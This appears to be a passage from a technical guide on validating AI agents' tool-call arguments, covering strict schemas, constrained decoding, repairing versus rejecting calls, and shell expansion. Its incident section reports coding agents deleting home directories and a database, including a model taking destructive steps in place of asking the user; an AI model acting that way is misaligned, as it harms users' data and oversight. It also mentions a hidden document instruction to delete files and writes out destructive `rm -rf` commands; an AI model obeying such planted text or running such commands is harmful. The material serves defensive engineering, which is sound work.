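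A single closest match can be wrong too. If the permitted values are `test-1` and `prod-1` and the model sends `"test-2"`, the closest match is `test-1`. But the model may have copied `test-2` correctly from an old document, and someone may have since shut that system down. Resetting `test-1` would then destroy the work of whoever is using it. Correcting the spelling assumes that the value is a misspelling of a permitted one, which a program cannot check from the text.

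tianpan.co's *Be Strict in What Your Tools Accept*, a developer's blog post from July 2026, makes the same point with a filter in which a tool changes `"deleted"` to `"delete"`. The post argues against every such correction, including `"decending"` to `"descending"`. For a sort order that seems too strict, since there is only one other direction and the result shows which one the tool used. Differences in capitals are also harmless as long as no two permitted values differ only in their capitals.

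For the database, the tool should return an error that lists the permitted values. Pydantic's standard message for a fixed set of choices already does this, and Ana could add a suggestion such as "did you mean preprod?" without having the tool act on it. The model can then choose a value based on the conversation, which the tool doesn't have access to. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, in which the calling model writes its request in ordinary language and a second model turns it into typed arguments.

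### When to convert, and what to record

As with unknown fields, leniency is easiest to defend in read-only calls, where a misread value usually causes nothing worse than a bad search. But an agent might act on the result, for example by requesting a list of files older than `"03/04/2026"` and deleting everything on it. A read-only tool should therefore still reject dates that can be read two ways.

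For tools that change something, Ana can limit conversion to cases that pass the test. Reversibility is easy to check in code, by converting the value back and comparing it with the original:

```python
def read_count(value):
    if type(value) is int:
        return value
    if type(value) is str:
        try:
            number = int(value)
        except ValueError:
            number = None
        if number is not None and str(number) == value:
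            return number
    raise ValueError(f"expected an integer, received {value!r}")
```

This function accepts `200` and `"200"`. It rejects `"007"`, because 7 converts back to `"7"`. It also rejects null, `"lots"`, and `true`, which Python would otherwise count as an integer. When Ana writes the tool, she has to decide for each field whether a value has only one reading.

oRPC's *Zod Smart Coercion*, an add-on for a TypeScript toolkit, applies another sensible limit. It converts a value only if the value doesn't already fit the schema, so where a field accepts both text and booleans, the text `"true"` stays as it is.

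The blog post's main objection to conversion is that it hides useful evidence. A model that starts to send numbers as text may have lost track of the schema, or the provider may have changed the model, and a rising number of rejected calls would reveal it. The post offers no measurements, but the reasoning is sound for conversions that leave no trace. A log entry for each one preserves most of the evidence:

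```json
{
  "tool": "delete_files",
  "field": "max_files",
  "received": "200",
  "used": 200,
  "rule": "digits to integer"
}
```

The harness has to save the received value before validation, because Ajv overwrites the original data when it converts a field or fills in a default. Ana can then count conversions for each tool and look into a sudden increase. The approval prompt should show the converted values, since that's what the tool will use. Conversion, like parsing, should happen only once, so that a gateway and the tool behind it can't read `"false"` differently.

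The tool should also report any conversion to the model. A short line in the result, such as `max_files: read the text "200" as the number 200`, lets the model catch a misreading and send the right type next time. That line comes too late if the call has already deleted files, so a tool that deletes files should reject any value whose meaning it would have to guess.

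## How schemas are enforced, and whether faulty calls should be repaired

A validator checks a tool call after the model has written it. A model provider can also use constrained decoding, which keeps the model from writing a call that breaks the schema. Anthropic and OpenAI use it in their strict modes. It prevents many malformed calls but not all, so developers still have to decide whether their software should repair a faulty call or reject it.

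### Constrained decoding

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the provider's software uses those probabilities to pick the next token. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the software picks.

The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every text the schema allows. For the version of `delete_files` with four required fields, the main rules would look roughly like this:

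```
call = '{"path":' string ',"recursive":' bool
       ',"dry_run":' bool ',"max_files":' integer '}'
bool = 'true' | 'false'
```

As the model writes, the software keeps track of its position in the grammar and works out which tokens could come next. It gives every other token a probability of zero. The remaining probabilities then add up to less than 1, so the software divides each of them by their sum. If `p(t)` is the model's own probability for a token `t`, and `A` is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is:

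```
p'(t) = p(t) / S    if t is in A
p'(t) = 0           if t is not in A

S = the sum of p(u) over every token u in A
```

Suppose the model has written `{"path":"build/cache","recursive":true,"dry_run":true,"max_files":200`. It could now close the object with a brace or start another key with a comma. With some invented probabilities, the step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | New probability |
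| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `}` | 0.70 | Yes | 0.946 |
| `,` | 0.25 | No, all four fields are written | 0 |
| `0` | 0.04 | Yes, 2000 is also an integer | 0.054 |
| All others | 0.01 | No | 0 |

The grammar prevents the model from starting an invented key, which it would otherwise do a quarter of the time. But it also slightly raises the chance of another zero, which would change Ana's limit from 200 files to 2,000. Dividing by the sum of the allowed tokens' probabilities increases each of them in the same proportion, including those of the wrong tokens.

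Optional fields cause a more awkward problem, because the grammar can force the model to set one unintentionally. If `max_files` were optional and still unwritten, the grammar would allow a comma after `"dry_run":true`, but then the only key it would allow is `max_files`. If the model wrote the comma to add a key called `note`, it would have to write `max_files` and a number instead. A validator would have rejected `note`, but it can't detect that the limit was unintended. Making every field required avoids this, because the model never chooses between closing the object and adding a key.

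### What the strict modes guarantee

A developer turns on strict mode by setting `strict: true` for a tool. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* then guarantees that the arguments follow the schema and that the tool name is valid. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* likewise promises output that follows the developer's schema. Both companies require `additionalProperties: false` on every object, so a developer can't accidentally let a nested object accept undeclared fields.

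Neither supports all of JSON Schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the exclusions and limits that also apply to strict tools.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optional fields | At most 24 across all strict schemas in a request | None, but a field can allow `null` |
| `minimum` and `maximum` | Not supported | Supported, except for fine-tuned models |
| Alternatives | `anyOf`, with restrictions, but not `oneOf` | `anyOf`, but not at the top level |
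| Recursive schemas | Not supported | Supported |
| Main size limits | 20 strict tools, 16 fields with alternative types | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 `enum` values |

Anthropic's limits are low because optional fields make grammars grow quickly. Each optional field can be present or absent, which roughly doubles part of the grammar, so ten of them allow 1,024 combinations. A request within the published limits can still fail with an error that its schema is too complex, or because compilation takes more than 180 seconds. Anthropic stores a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but must recompile when the developer changes a schema or the set of tools.

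An agent connected to several MCP servers can easily have more than 20 tools. Anthropic recommends reserving strict mode for tools where a violation would cause real problems. Ana would prioritize `delete_files` over a search tool.

Her schema needs changes first, because it has `minLength` on the path and `minimum` on the file limit, and Anthropic's interface returns an error for either keyword. She can replace the first with `"pattern": "^.+$"`, which requires at least one character. For the second, she could list the permitted limits, such as 10, 50, 200 and 1000, under `enum`, as Anthropic's flight-booking example does for the number of passengers. The list would also have ruled out the extra zero, because 2000 is not on it.

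With OpenAI, a schema with four required fields needs no changes. A developer who wants an optional limit has to let the model write `null`, and must then decide what a null limit means before the tool deletes anything.

### Why the tool still has to check

Both companies advertise in their documentation that developers no longer need to validate the output, but they also describe cases in which it may not fit the schema. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. If the output reaches its maximum length, it stops even if it is incomplete. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that the capitalization of `enum` values will match the schema. If the schema permits `Conversation topic 3`, the model can return `Conversation Topic 3` without any error or warning.

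A call that stops halfway is most dangerous if the harness tries to complete it. Suppose Ana uses her original schema, without strict mode, and the output ends like this:

```
{"recursive": true, "path": "build
```

A repair library that adds the missing quotation mark and brace turns the truncated call into valid JSON that requests deletion of the whole `build` directory, although the model was about to write `build/cache`. The schema with four required fields would reject the repaired call because `dry_run` and `max_files` are missing. Still, it is better to discard a truncated call than to complete it, and the harness can do this before parsing because both interfaces report why the output ended.

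Strict mode also protects only calls from models that have it turned on. An MCP server receives calls from many clients and cannot detect how each call was generated. Rules that the provider's grammar leaves out, such as a minimum value, still need a separate check.

A harness should also check that the tool name in each call is on the list of tools it sent with that request. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of eight coding agents, found that Anthropic's interface did not make this check, while the interfaces for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did. Anthropic now guarantees a valid name for strict tools, but many requests don't use strict mode. The check matters particularly because Model Context Protocol lets a server show different tools to users with different permissions, and leaving a tool off the list does not disable it if the harness or server will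 run any name it receives.

### The protocol's rules since July 2026

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) input schema can now use any JSON Schema 2020-12 keyword, but its top level must still have the type `object` because tool arguments are always objects, according to the proposal behind the change.

A schema can name the version of JSON Schema it uses. If it doesn't, Model Context Protocol's *Establish JSON Schema 2020-12 as Default Dialect* makes 2020-12 the default. Before there was a default, two programs could read the same schema differently. For example, an older validator might not support `unevaluatedProperties` and would then ignore it, so the receiving side could accept extra properties that the developer believed the schema would reject.

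The July 2026 list of changes to the Model Context Protocol also includes rules for references and complexity. A schema can include another schema through the keyword `$ref`, even one at a web address. According to Caldeira, software must not fetch external references automatically, and should limit both schema depth and validation time. Without these limits, a malicious server could make a client contact an address of the server's choice, or keep it busy with a schema that takes extremely long to evaluate.

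The Model Context Protocol's documents are not fully consistent about how to classify invalid arguments. Under the proposal on validation, they are tool execution errors, marked `isError: true`, but a draft of the reference still lists them under error code -32602, a protocol error. Until all servers follow the same rule, the safest choice for a harness is to pass both kinds of error to the model.

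MCP allows a larger schema vocabulary than strict modes accept. For example, Caldeira's schema for bank transfers uses `oneOf`, so Anthropic's strict mode would not accept it unchanged. A developer can publish the complete schema for validation and give the model provider a simplified copy, but then has to keep the two consistent.

### Invented keys in correct edits

In July 2026, Ronacher investigated a fault in the coding harness Pi that occurs at the point where an object can close or continue. Pi's edit tool accepts a list of replacements, each with an `oldText` and a `newText`. Two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added a key of their own:

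```json
{
  "oldText": "...",
  "newText": "...",
  "requireUnique": true
}
```

Other invented keys included `matchCase`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`. Pi rejected these calls and asked the model to try again. In the failed calls Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were exactly right, and only the extra key was wrong. None of the older Claude models invented keys, nor did any of the OpenAI Codex models he tried.

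A fresh request to edit a file did not trigger the fault. Ronacher could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user, in which the model had already read files, diagnosed a problem and written a longer edit. When he continued that user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's calls failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and turning on strict mode eliminated the fault in his runs.

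Ronacher hypothesises that the models learned this behaviour from a harness that tolerates malformed calls. Claude Code's client accepts alternative field names, converts types, repairs broken Unicode and silently drops unknown keys. If Anthropic trained the models in Claude Code or something similar, and rewarded them for completing tasks, a slightly malformed edit would have received the same reward as a correct one. Claude Code's edit tool has an optional field called `replace_all`. Ronacher suggests that the models learned to expect one more field in an edit, and make up a name for it when Pi's schema doesn't have one. That would explain why the keys differ so much between calls.

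The explanation fits what he saw, but he had no access to Anthropic's training and could read only the compressed code of its client. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides the harness, and the 20% figure comes from a single continued session. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one in a harness that repairs faulty calls and one in a harness that rejects them, and compare them on an unfamiliar tool. The success of strict mode isn't evidence either way, because strict mode would block invented keys whatever caused them.

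### What the experiments measured

Three experiments from 2026 measured parts of this more systematically, though all have limitations. In their pilot, Sigdel and Baral ran the small Qwen model on eight tasks under three conditions, with four step limits and three random seeds. Twelve runs timed out, leaving 276. The figures below are averages over the step limits.

| Tool description | Calls that broke the schema | Calls that failed when run | Valid but useless calls | Tasks solved |
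| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prose | 5.39 | 0.54 | 0.93 | None |
| JSON Schema | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 | None |
| JSON Schema with detailed errors | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 | None |

Wasted calls totaled 6.86 with prose and 6.75 with schemas, against an average step limit of seven, so nearly every step failed in all three conditions. The schemas mostly turned malformed calls into useless ones. Part of that shift is built into the measurement, because only a valid call can count as useless. Detailed error messages made no difference, but a model this small may not be able to use them.

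Fox (2026) tested more capable models in *Do stricter MCP tool schemas increase agent reliability?* and expected stricter types to improve results. She gave an agent 17 requests to record an expense, such as "Two Mondays ago I spent $8.75 on coffee", and varied the schema of one tool. For the date field, she compared plain text, text with a description of the format, a date type and a regular expression. With all four versions, GPT-4.1-mini got 12 of the 17 dates right, GPT-4o got 15 and GPT-5.3-Codex got 17. GPT-4.1-mini always used the correct format, and its mistakes were in date arithmetic.

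Results for the spending category were less clear. GPT-4.1-mini chose correctly in 13 of 16 calls with only a list of permitted values, and in 14 of 15 with a written description. With both, it called the tool all 17 times and chose correctly 15 times, but the definition took about twice as many tokens. These differences are too small to rank the versions. When GPT-4o received two tools with the same category schema, declared differently in the server's code, it scored 15 with one and 14 with the other. Some answers were debatable, such as whether a spa treatment counts as health or beauty.

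Fox's results suggest that good models already write well-formed values for familiar formats, and that descriptions help them more with ambiguous choices. She still prefers strict types because they make the server's own code safer. Her test could not measure how much damage a strict schema prevents, because recording a misclassified expense does no damage.

In the simulator built by Zhang and colleagues, fixed rules caught all the errors of form in a test set. A model that checks whether values make sense caught between 63% and 71% of the errors of meaning, such as `Apple Inc.` in a field that needed the stock symbol `AAPL`. The rate depended on which model did the checking. The simulator rejected no correct arguments.

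### An error the model can act on

The usefulness of rejecting a call depends on what the model learns from it. Suppose it sends this:

```json
{
  "path": "build/cache",
  "recursive": true,
  "dryRun": true,
  "max_files": "lots"
}
```

A good reply from `delete_files` would be:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Invalid arguments. No files were deleted.\n- dryRun: unknown field. Did you mean dry_run?\n- dry_run: required, must be true or false.\n- max_files: must be an integer of at least 1, received \"lots\".\nAllowed fields: path, recursive, dry_run, max_files."
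    }
  ]
}
```

Because the message states that no files were deleted, the model can safely repeat the call without first finding out what happened, as it would have to after an unexplained failure. The message also lists every problem at once, so one more attempt should be enough.

Caldeira's demonstration shows what happens without such details. The agent's first call requests a $12,500 transfer but omits the required approval code. One version of the tool returns only "transfer rejected", and the agent stops. The other names the missing field, and the agent copies the code from the user's instructions and succeeds on its second attempt. Caldeira deliberately left the code out of the first call to produce this contrast, so the demonstration illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it helps.

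It also shows a risk of helpful error messages, because a model told that an approval code is missing might make one up. Caldeira's agent may only copy a code that the user has supplied, and he notes that a real bank would have to verify the approval on its own server. Similarly, if `delete_files` refuses because a directory contains 40,000 files, the model could raise `max_files` to 50,000. The error message should state that the limit was exceeded and that the user has to decide, and the harness should enforce that requirement.

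Retries also need a limit. Caldeira recommends a maximum number of attempts and a record of the arguments already tried, so the agent can't repeat a failed call. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple task benefited mostly from the first retry. Allowing up to three retries raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.25% to 96.5%, while the average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1 cent to 2.6 cents. Those retries ran in the simulator and followed feedback on the whole task, so they are only a rough guide to the time and money needed to correct a malformed call.

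Some systems use rejection to choose between several attempts. *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) split a long list of tools into small groups, had the model attempt the task with each group, and discarded calls with a wrong tool name, wrong fields or wrong types. The model then chose again from the tools whose calls had passed. With 20 tools to choose from, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 29.5 to 54.6. Shortlisting the most relevant tools alone raised it to 45.3, so the schema check can explain at most part of the gain.

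### Repairing a call or sending it back

Ronacher's case is a good argument for repairing calls. The edits were correct, and a harness that dropped the extra key would have applied them immediately. Rejecting them made the model write several hundred tokens again. If a fifth of all calls fail independently, each edit takes 1.25 attempts on average. An agent limited to three steps loses a third of them to one rejected call. A model as weak as the one in Sigdel and Baral's pilot may never correct its call, and then it can only get anything done if the harness repairs the call.

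But dropping the key is safe only if it has no bearing on the edit. `cost` and `notes` have no obvious effect, but `requireUnique: true` could mean that the tool should make the change only if the old text occurs exactly once. If the tool replaces the first match it finds, a harness that drops this key could change the wrong part of the file. Ronacher was probably right that the keys were nonsense, but a harness has no way to confirm that when it receives the call, and asking the model to send it again is much easier than finding a misplaced edit later.

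Repairing faulty calls also hides errors from users. Pi's users noticed the invented keys because Pi rejected them. Claude Code silently removes unknown keys, so its users would not have noticed them. If Ronacher's hypothesis is correct, this tolerance also made the models worse at using other harnesses.

Internet engineers have had a similar debate for decades. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited many of the early internet standards, advised developers to be conservative in what they send and "liberal in what you accept from others". This advice, known as Postel's principle, helped programs by different developers communicate despite small faults. In RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, Martin Thomson and David Schinazi (2023) describe the long-term harm. When receivers tolerate a fault, the sender's developer has little reason to fix it, and other programs come to depend on it. New receivers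 then have to accept the fault to work at all. Thomson and Schinazi argue for maintaining protocols actively and treating some faults as fatal errors so that they get attention. Ronacher fears the same will happen with agents, so that every harness has to imitate the quirks of Claude Code.

Tolerating errors is less useful with models than it was in Postel's time, when a strict receiver could not communicate with a faulty program until somebody updated it. A model can correct a rejected call within seconds. But Ana can't retrain the model, so she has to deal with the same mistake in every session until its provider fixes it. Strict mode is the best solution where it is available, because it prevents the model from writing calls that break the schema, which leaves none to repair or reject.

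For the remaining calls, a harness can repair searches and reject malformed writes:

```python
READ_ONLY = {"search_files", "list_directory"}

def receive(name, arguments, offered):
    if name not in offered:
        return error(f"unknown tool {name!r}")

    problems = validate(name, arguments)
    if problems and name in READ_ONLY:
        repaired, changes = repair(name, arguments)
        if not validate(name, repaired):
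            log(name, arguments, repaired, changes)
            return run(name, repaired, note=changes)

    if problems:
        return error(problems)
    return run(name, arguments)
```

If the model calls `search_files` with an invented `reason` field, the harness drops the field, runs the search and mentions the change in the result. If the model adds the same field to `delete_files`, it gets an error. The harness treats any tool Ana forgets to classify as a write, so an oversight causes an unnecessary retry at worst. She keeps the list herself because a server may mislabel its tool as read-only. The `repair` function should make only harmless changes, such as reading `"20"` as 20.

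### What a valid call leaves open

A call can fit the schema and still be wrong. When Fox repeated her test with a second agent framework, every date was off by one day, and she suspected that the framework gave the model the date in a different time zone. Strict mode would have accepted all of these dates because they were in the right format.

The schema also doesn't show who is behind a request. Surapani and colleagues distinguish whose authority an agent is using from where the content that prompted the call came from. If a document in Ana's project contains a hidden instruction to delete `src` and the model follows it, the resulting call can have four correct fields of the correct types. To reject it, the harness would need a record of what Ana had asked for, or at least of which directories she was willing to lose.

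Even the target may be undetermined. Every schema shown so far accepts `"path": "$BUILD_DIR/cache"` because the value is a non-empty string, but the directory it names depends on a variable defined outside the schema.

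## Variables, home-directory shortcuts and wildcards left in arguments

`BUILD_DIR` is an environment variable, a named piece of text stored with each running program. A program has to replace the name with its value before anyone can tell which directory `$BUILD_DIR/cache` refers to. Programmers call this expansion, and it applies to other shorthand too. A tilde at the start of a path stands for the user's home directory, so `~/notes` means `/home/ana/notes` when Ana writes it. An asterisk is a wildcard, and `build/*` means everything in `build` except names that start with a dot. Placeholders such as `{{workspace}}`, which come from templates and configuration files, work much like variables.

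The operating system does not expand variables, home-directory shortcuts or wildcards. If a program passes `~/notes` to Linux for deletion, Linux looks for a directory named `~` in the program's working directory. Another program has to expand the path first, and several of the programs an agent uses might do so.

### Who does the expanding

If an earlier command listed Ana's variables, the model can replace the variable with its value and send `/home/ana/project/build/cache`. Otherwise, it has to guess the value or leave the variable in. The harness may fill in placeholders before it passes the call on, and the tool's code may use a library function that expands variables. If the tool passes the text to a shell, a program such as Bash that reads commands as text and runs them, the shell expands it whether or not Ana wanted that.

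These programs treat a variable without a value differently:

| What does the expanding | Result for `BUILD_DIR` with no value |
| --- | --- |
| Python's `os.path.expandvars` | `$BUILD_DIR/cache` |
| Bash, or Go's `os.ExpandEnv` | `/cache` |
| Jinja, a Python template library | `/cache` |
| A JavaScript template string | `undefined/cache` |

Python's result is the easiest to catch because it still contains the dollar sign. `/cache` is harder to catch because it is an ordinary absolute path, and nothing in it shows that a variable is missing. If the harness filled in the template, `delete_files` receives `/cache` and has no placeholder to reject, so the program that replaces the variables has to raise the error. Jinja has a setting for this, `StrictUndefined`, but it is off by default.

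### Checking one target and deleting another

Suppose the harness checks that every target is inside the workspace, `/home/ana/project`. A call to delete `$BUILD_DIR/cache` passes, because the harness joins that path to the workspace path and gets `/home/ana/project/$BUILD_DIR/cache`. The tool then gives the original path to a shell in which `BUILD_DIR` is `/srv/builds`, and the shell deletes `/srv/builds/cache`.

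Expanding the path before the check helps only if the checker uses the same values as the program that runs the command. A harness running as Ana has `/home/ana` as its home directory, but a command it runs as the administrator in a container may have `/root`. A rule that protects `~/.ssh` would then protect the wrong directory. According to the description that Navigara reproduces, a code change to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, addresses this mismatch by resolving home-relative deny rules, project directories and temporary directories from the context of the executor, the component that runs the command.

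Some harnesses compare a command's text with a list of forbidden patterns without expanding it first. A rule against `rm -rf ~` does not match `rm -rf "$HOME"`, although both delete the home directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. gentic.news notes the same gap in deny rules for Claude Code. Codex's rules engine can split simple compound commands, but Aident's *How to Prevent Codex from Deleting Files* warns that it can treat more advanced shell syntax as a single call to Bash, so a rule about `rm` might never apply to the `rm` inside.

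### The order of expansion in Bash

Bash expands a command in a fixed order before it starts the program that the command names.

| Step | What Bash does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Writes out alternatives in braces | `build/{cache,tmp}` becomes `build/cache build/tmp` |
| 2 | Replaces tildes, variables, arithmetic and embedded commands, from left to right | `~/notes` becomes `/home/ana/notes` |
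| 3 | Splits unquoted results of step 2 at spaces, tabs and line breaks | A value of `my project` becomes two arguments |
| 4 | Replaces unquoted wildcards with the names that match | `*.log` becomes `a.log b.log` |
| 5 | Removes the quotation marks | `"build"` becomes `build` |

Take a command that a careful programmer might write to empty the build directory:

```bash
rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
```

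If `BUILD_DIR` is `/home/ana/project/build`, the command works as intended. If the variable is unset, step 1 changes nothing and step 2 replaces the variable with nothing, which leaves `""/*`. Step 3 splits nothing, because the quoted text is empty and the quotation marks would prevent splitting anyway. The asterisk is outside the quotation marks, so in step 4 Bash expands `/*` to `/bin`, `/boot`, `/etc`, `/home` and the other top-level directories. `rm` receives only that list, without the variable or the asterisk.

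The Linux version of `rm` normally refuses to delete `/`, but that protection doesn't apply here because none of the arguments is `/` itself. Ana's account can't delete system files, so `rm` would print many "Permission denied" messages for `/bin` and `/etc`, then reach `/home/ana` and delete everything she owns. Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, retells a user's report from October 2025 in which Claude Code ran a deletion that started from the root. The log had thousands of "Permission denied" messages, and every file the user owned was gone. An expanded `/*` would explain this, though other commands could too.

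Bash expands tildes before variables, so a tilde inside a variable's value stays a tilde. If `CACHE` has the value `~/cache`, then `mkdir -p "$CACHE"` creates a directory named `~` in the working directory. Zsh, the default shell on macOS, does not split unquoted variables at spaces, and it reports an error when a wildcard matches nothing, where Bash passes the pattern on unchanged. A checker that imitates Bash will therefore sometimes be wrong about a command that runs in Zsh.

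### Five deletions

Between November 2025 and August 2026, users of coding agents lost files in at least five ways that involved expansion or a misused variable. Four of the accounts below each come from a single user, and nobody has independently confirmed them. OpenAI investigated the fifth, the deletions by GPT-5.6.

The November 2025 case comes from a bug report about Claude Code, and Docker also describes it. The agent had created a directory literally named `~` by mistake and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. The agent had written the directory's name correctly, but the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the user's home directory before `rm` started. `rm -rf ./~` would have removed the intended directory, because Bash expands a tilde only at the start of a word.

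In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. It ran this command:

```bash
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three directories in the `rm -rf` command were plausible targets, but the fourth, `~/`, was the user's home directory. Willison (2025) quotes the diagnosis that Claude later gave the user, based on the log. The command also deleted the Mac's password store, so Claude Code could no longer log in. `rm -rf ~` would have deleted the same files, although Docker blames "a single trailing slash". It is not known why the model added `~/`.

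The most widely reported deletions came in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects the complaints. Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, reported that the model had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup, and the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, replied that OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports". According to his statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the deletions mostly happened when Codex had full access to the machine, without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions. The model tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the home directory, at a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

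Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* describes this as clearing the variable. That alone would have deleted nothing, since a variable only holds the path. Sottiaux did not give the exact commands, but redefining `HOME` can easily go wrong in a shell:

```bash
HOME=/tmp/test-home rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The command `HOME=/tmp/test-home rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the real home directory, not `/tmp/test-home`. Bash expands `"$HOME"` while the variable still has its old value, and the new value applies only inside `rm`. Redefining `HOME` in a separate call is no safer if the harness starts a new shell for every command, because the new value is lost when the first shell exits.

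OpenAI's explanation doesn't obviously cover Lemos's database. Lemos said the model had decided by itself to run "destructive integration tests", which is a different mistake from misusing `HOME`. OpenAI's system card for the model may be more relevant. According to the summary in The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the model may look for another route and take destructive steps instead of asking the user, and prompts that demand persistence make this worse.

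In August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a 700 GB home directory while his agent was testing a safeguard against deletions. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports his account. He had asked Claude for a script that would give each agent its own folder under `/tmp` and delete it afterwards. One test checked that the script would refuse dangerous targets, including his home directory, and the script did identify them as dangerous. The test then cleaned up after itself using the same variable name. A minimal version of the mistake would look like this:

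```bash
target="$HOME"
is_protected "$target" && echo "refused, as expected"

# Clean up after the test
rm -rf "$target"
```

The last line should have removed the test's temporary files, but `target` still held the home directory. Before the test ran, Anthropic's harness had classed the script as risky and switched to an older model, Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware speculates that the stronger model might have noticed the conflict, but nobody ran the same task with both models.

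The other August deletion happened on Windows, where a user asked Codex to inspect logs of its earlier sessions. Vaughan retells the user's bug report in *Data as Code*. Codex put the name of a log file where Bash expects a program, so Bash ran the log as a script. The log began with the model's standing instructions, which included `rm -rf $HOME` in backticks as an example of a command it must never run. Backticks tell Bash to run the enclosed text as a command and insert its output (part of step 2), even inside the double quotation marks that JSON puts around every string. Bash ran the example and deleted the home directory.

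### A file tool that never expands

The simplest protection for `delete_files` is to treat its `path` as plain text. Ana's code should not call `expandvars`, `expanduser` or a shell. If the model sends `$HOME`, the tool looks for a file with that name in the working directory and finds none.

That is already fairly safe for a deletion, but it is not enough for a tool that creates files. A call to write `~/notes.txt` may create a directory named `~` in the workspace, and an agent may later try to remove that directory with a shell command, as happened in November 2025. Ana's tools should therefore reject a path that looks unexpanded and tell the model why.

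A blanket ban would also reject real files, because `$` and `~` are legal in file names. Java compilers produce names such as `Outer$Inner.class`, Microsoft Word puts `~$` at the start of its lock files, and some web frameworks use names such as `posts.$postId.tsx`, where `$postId` looks like a variable. Other frameworks use square brackets, which are wildcards in a shell. Checking whether such a file exists doesn't show what the model meant. In the November case, a directory named `~` existed, but a model that sent `~` could still have meant the home directory.

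The model can settle it by stating that the name is literal. Ana adds an optional boolean field called `literal` to her schema, and this check to her code:

```python
import re

SHORTHAND = re.compile(r"^~|[$`*?\[{<]|%\w+%")

def check_text(path, literal=False):
    if not literal and SHORTHAND.search(path):
        raise ValueError(
            f"{path!r} looks like it needs expansion. "
            "No files were deleted. Send the full path, or set "
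            "literal to true if the file name contains these characters."
        )
```

The pattern matches a tilde only at the start, so backup files such as `notes.txt~` pass. It also catches Windows variables such as `%TEMP%` and placeholders such as `<project>/build`. The `literal` field can safely be optional because setting it to true never makes the tool expand anything. If the model sets it by mistake for a path containing `$HOME`, the worst result is a "file not found" error.

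Ana can enforce this rule in the tool's code by returning an error, so that the model can look up the variable's value before trying again. Putting the rule in the schema as a `pattern` could backfire in strict mode, because constrained decoding would prevent the model from writing a dollar sign and force it to continue with some other path. The model might guess `build/cache`, and the tool couldn't detect that the path had replaced a variable.

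*The blast radius principle* (2026) similarly recommends that a command to drop a database contain the database's explicit name and never a variable.

### Argument lists instead of shell strings

If `delete_files` has to start another program, it can pass the arguments as a list or build one line of text for a shell:

```python
# A shell reads this text and expands it
subprocess.run(f"rm -rf {path}", shell=True)

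# rm receives the path exactly as it is
subprocess.run(["rm", "-rf", "--", path])
```

With the first version, the path `build; rm -rf ~` would run two commands, while with the second, `rm` treats the whole string as one file name. The `--` marks the end of the options, so a file name that starts with a dash can't act as an option.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that researchers could hide commands in GitHub branch names, which Codex passed to a shell without making them safe. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability by adding better validation and escaping, which marks special characters so that the shell treats them as text. Passing the branch name in an argument list makes escaping unnecessary, because no shell reads the name.

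Many harnesses also give the model a general tool for running commands, where passing arguments as a list may not prevent expansion. `["bash", "-lc", "rm -rf ~"]` is an argument list, but its last item is a shell command, and Bash will expand the `~` as usual. Agents use pipes, loops and redirection all the time, so Ana would lose a lot by removing the shell completely. She can at least have the harness refuse any deletions it recognises in shell commands and point the model to `delete_files`.

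### Stopping on missing values

When a shell is necessary, the setting `set -u` at least makes Bash stop with an error when a command uses an unset variable. A harness can turn it on for each command by starting Bash with `-u`, but scripts that the command runs in a new Bash process don't normally inherit it.

`set -u` does not catch a variable that exists but is empty. If `BUILD_DIR` comes from a command that failed without printing anything, its value is an empty string, and `"$BUILD_DIR"/*` still becomes `/*`. The form `${BUILD_DIR:?}` covers both cases:

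```bash
rm -rf "${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*
```

With `${BUILD_DIR:?}`, Bash reports an error and doesn't run `rm` if the variable is unset or empty. Without the colon, `${BUILD_DIR?}` catches only an unset variable. The harness can impose `set -u`, but it can't impose `:?`, which whoever writes the command, here usually the model, has to include each time. Neither `set -u` nor `:?` catches a wrong value. With `BUILD_DIR=/`, the command still runs and deletes as much as the permissions allow.

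### Expanding before the check

A harness can also expand the command itself, check the result, and show it to the user. For the command from December 2025, an approval prompt could look like this if Ana's agent had run it:

```text
Command:  rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
Deletes:  /home/ana/project/tests
          /home/ana/project/patches
          /home/ana/project/plan
          /home/ana   (entire home directory)
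```

After approval, the harness must delete exactly those four paths. If it passed the original text to a shell, the shell would expand it again, possibly with different values. Wildcards must not be expanded again either, because a file that appears after the check might match the second time.

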